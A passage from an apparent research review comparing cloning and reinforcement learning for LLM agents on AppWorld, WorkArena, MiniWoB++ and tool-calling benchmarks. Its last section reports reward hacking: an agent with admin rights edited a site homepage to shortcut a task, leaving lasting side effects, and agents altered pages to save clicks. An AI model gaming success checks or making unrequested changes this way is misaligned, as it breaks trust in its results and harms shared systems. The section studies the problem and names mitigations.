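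Some of what a model learns in training can also come from outside it. Zhai and colleagues gave GPT-4o a map of which functions supply the inputs that other functions need. With this map and no training on AppWorld, GPT-4o completed 67.1% of the benchmark's normal tasks and 40.2% of its challenge tasks.

#### Web agents

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) examines how to divide a fixed amount of compute between cloning and reinforcement learning. The researchers cloned successful trajectories from Llama-3.3-70B into Llama-3.1-8B and started GRPO at different points during the cloning. Because the results depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate, they ran 1,370 configurations.

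The table shows success rates on WorkArena and on MiniWoB++, a set of short web tasks. "Familiar" means a kind of task that was in training, but with new details, and "new" means a kind that was not in training.

| Training | MiniWoB++, familiar | MiniWoB++, new | WorkArena, familiar | WorkArena, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| GRPO alone | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
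| SFT alone | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |

Reinforcement learning alone did not improve success on familiar WorkArena tasks, where the untrained model succeeded only 8% of the time. Applied after SFT, it raised success by seven points. On MiniWoB++, SFT followed by reinforcement learning matched the best score of pure SFT with about 6 exaFLOPs of compute instead of 11, partly because generating demonstrations with the large teacher takes a lot of compute. The best time to switch to reinforcement learning was early in SFT but not at the very start, which fits the idea that cloning should make successes likely without removing too much variety.

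Even the combination never solved 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks. Vattikonda and colleagues blame the teacher's limits and the lack of informative rewards.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers replaced GRPO with rejection sampling because it was more stable. On familiar tasks, it added 8 points to SFT on MiniWoB++ and 7.5 on WorkArena, compared with 12 and 7 for GRPO with Llama. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from practising on fresh attempts, even when the agent learns only from its successes, though the comparison isn't controlled because the models differ. All these scores are the best of many runs, so a developer with a smaller budget should expect lower ones.

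#### Tool calling

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, examined how computation is used when GRPO trains a model to call tools. Up to 80% of the prompts gave no training signal because every answer generated for the same prompt received the same score. Updating the weights took three to five times as much computation as generating the answers.

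Two changes let training reach similar performance 1.7 times as fast on single calls and 2.6 times as fast on conversations with several turns. The first was to skip a prompt in the next pass through the data if the model had answered it correctly every time in the current pass. The second was to update the weights using only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group.

A better prompt improved Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks more than reinforcement learning did. A few extra instructions raised the score from 22.7% to 37.2%, and training then raised it to 39.4%. On ACEBench, another tool-use test, training raised the score from 65.4% to 77.5%. An earlier run with fewer than half as many examples reached only 66.0%, so most of the gain came from using more data.

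Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with SFT or DPO. Each of their groups consists of alternative next replies that the model being trained generates from the same recorded history, rather than from situations its own actions led to. Like Agentic-DPO, this form of online reinforcement learning therefore gives the agent no practice at dealing with the consequences of its own mistakes.

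#### Combining the stages

These methods are often used in sequence. The Think version of Olmo 3 was trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, while Vattikonda and colleagues went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. Pu and colleagues used neither SFT nor DPO on AppWorld, but they started from a model that could already write code and follow instructions. The case for demonstrations is stronger when the starting model is less capable at the task.

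### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made this claim in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the appearance of the task. Models trained by reinforcement learning performed better after the changes, while SFT models tended to apply the old rules. The paper also found that SFT before reinforcement learning helped, because it taught the model to answer in a consistent format.

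The web-agent results don't fit the slogan. SFT raised success on MiniWoB++ by 26 points on familiar tasks and 20 on new ones, and on WorkArena by 20 and 22, so most or all of the gain carried over to new tasks. Adding GRPO raised success by a further 12 and 7 points on MiniWoB++, and by 7 and 2 on WorkArena, so the gain from reinforcement learning transferred less well. However, some of these differences are close to the margin of error, and for some agents WorkArena's new tasks are easier than the familiar ones.

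AppWorld gives the claim more support, since GRPO matched repeated rejection sampling on familiar apps and beat it by nearly seven points on unfamiliar ones. But rejection sampling also learns from the agent's own attempts, so the result may reflect the value of learning from failures more than a general weakness of supervised training.

The studies also test different kinds of generalisation. Chu and colleagues changed the rules of a card game so that a memorised answer became wrong, which made copied habits a liability. Copied habits help on a new web task because it usually keeps the old conventions, such as how to click a button or fill in a form. An agent working for a shop faces something closer to the card game if the refund policy changes every month, and something closer to the web tasks if the shop only adds new products.

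### Can reinforcement learning find behaviour that the starting model lacked?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems, trained models did better than their starting models when given one or a few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the starting models caught up and often solved more.

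Pu and colleagues argue instead that their AppWorld agent does more than sharpen what the base model could already do, and that earlier limits came from training with too few attempts and letting the policy drift. A rise of more than 50 points is impressive, but single-attempt scores can't show whether the agent gained new abilities. If the starting model could complete nearly all of the tasks given several hundred tries, the same rise could come from making rare successes common. The relevant comparison is between the trained agent and the starting model when both have many attempts.

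Agents might go further than Yue and colleagues' models because training changes which behaviors an agent produces, and so which ones GRPO can reinforce. Suppose a long task needs five skills, each of which the starting model shows 5% of the time. If the skills are independent, it completes the task about three times in ten million attempts. Training on easier tasks that each need one skill could raise every skill to 90%. The agent would then complete the long task 59% of the time, even though the starting model would not have succeeded once in any realistic number of attempts.

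Whether this counts as new behaviour is partly a matter of definition, since every skill was present at the start. In practice, more reinforcement learning of the same kind is unlikely to help if the training tasks don't include steps that the agent can already manage occasionally, as with the 14 unsolved WorkArena tasks, but a demonstration can supply the missing step directly.

### What exploration costs

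At 32 attempts per task, one pass through AppWorld's 105 training tasks takes 3,360 attempts. If each attempt runs 30 turns, that is about 100,000 turns, and training makes many passes. Cloning the same number of stored trajectories doesn't require running the environment.

GRPO also needs every attempt in a group to start from the same state. A simulated shop can restore its database before each of the four attempts at the refund, but in a live shop the first attempt sends the customer their money, so the second starts from a different state. A developer without a resettable copy of the environment has to build a simulation, and the agent may then learn things that are true only of the simulation.

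Live services cause another problem when they fail through no fault of the agent. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), which trains a web-search agent, removes failed attempts caused by timeouts or server errors so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid good searches. It also removes failures in which the agent wrote too much or used up all its turns. This makes training more stable, but an agent that keeps searching until its turns run out isn't penalized.

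#### Satisfying the verifier

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, including shortcuts the developer didn't foresee. Vattikonda and colleagues saw this on a WorkArena task in which the agent had to order hardware. Their agents had full administrator rights, and one edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form instead of finding the form through the catalogue. The attempt met the success condition, so it counted as a success in training.

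The edited homepage also stayed in place after the attempt ended. Agents that used the site later found a changed page and failed for reasons unrelated to their policies, which corrupted their rewards too. More generally, the researchers found that agents created and deleted parts of pages to save clicks.

GRPO can spread such a shortcut quickly. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds by using it and the other seven fail, that attempt's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6. Rejection sampling and preference training on the agent's own attempts would also favour the shortcut, whereas a clone would copy it only if it appeared in the demonstrations. Vattikonda and colleagues recommend restricting what agents can change. Verifiers can also check for side effects. For example, AppWorld's verifiers fail an attempt that makes changes the user didn't request.
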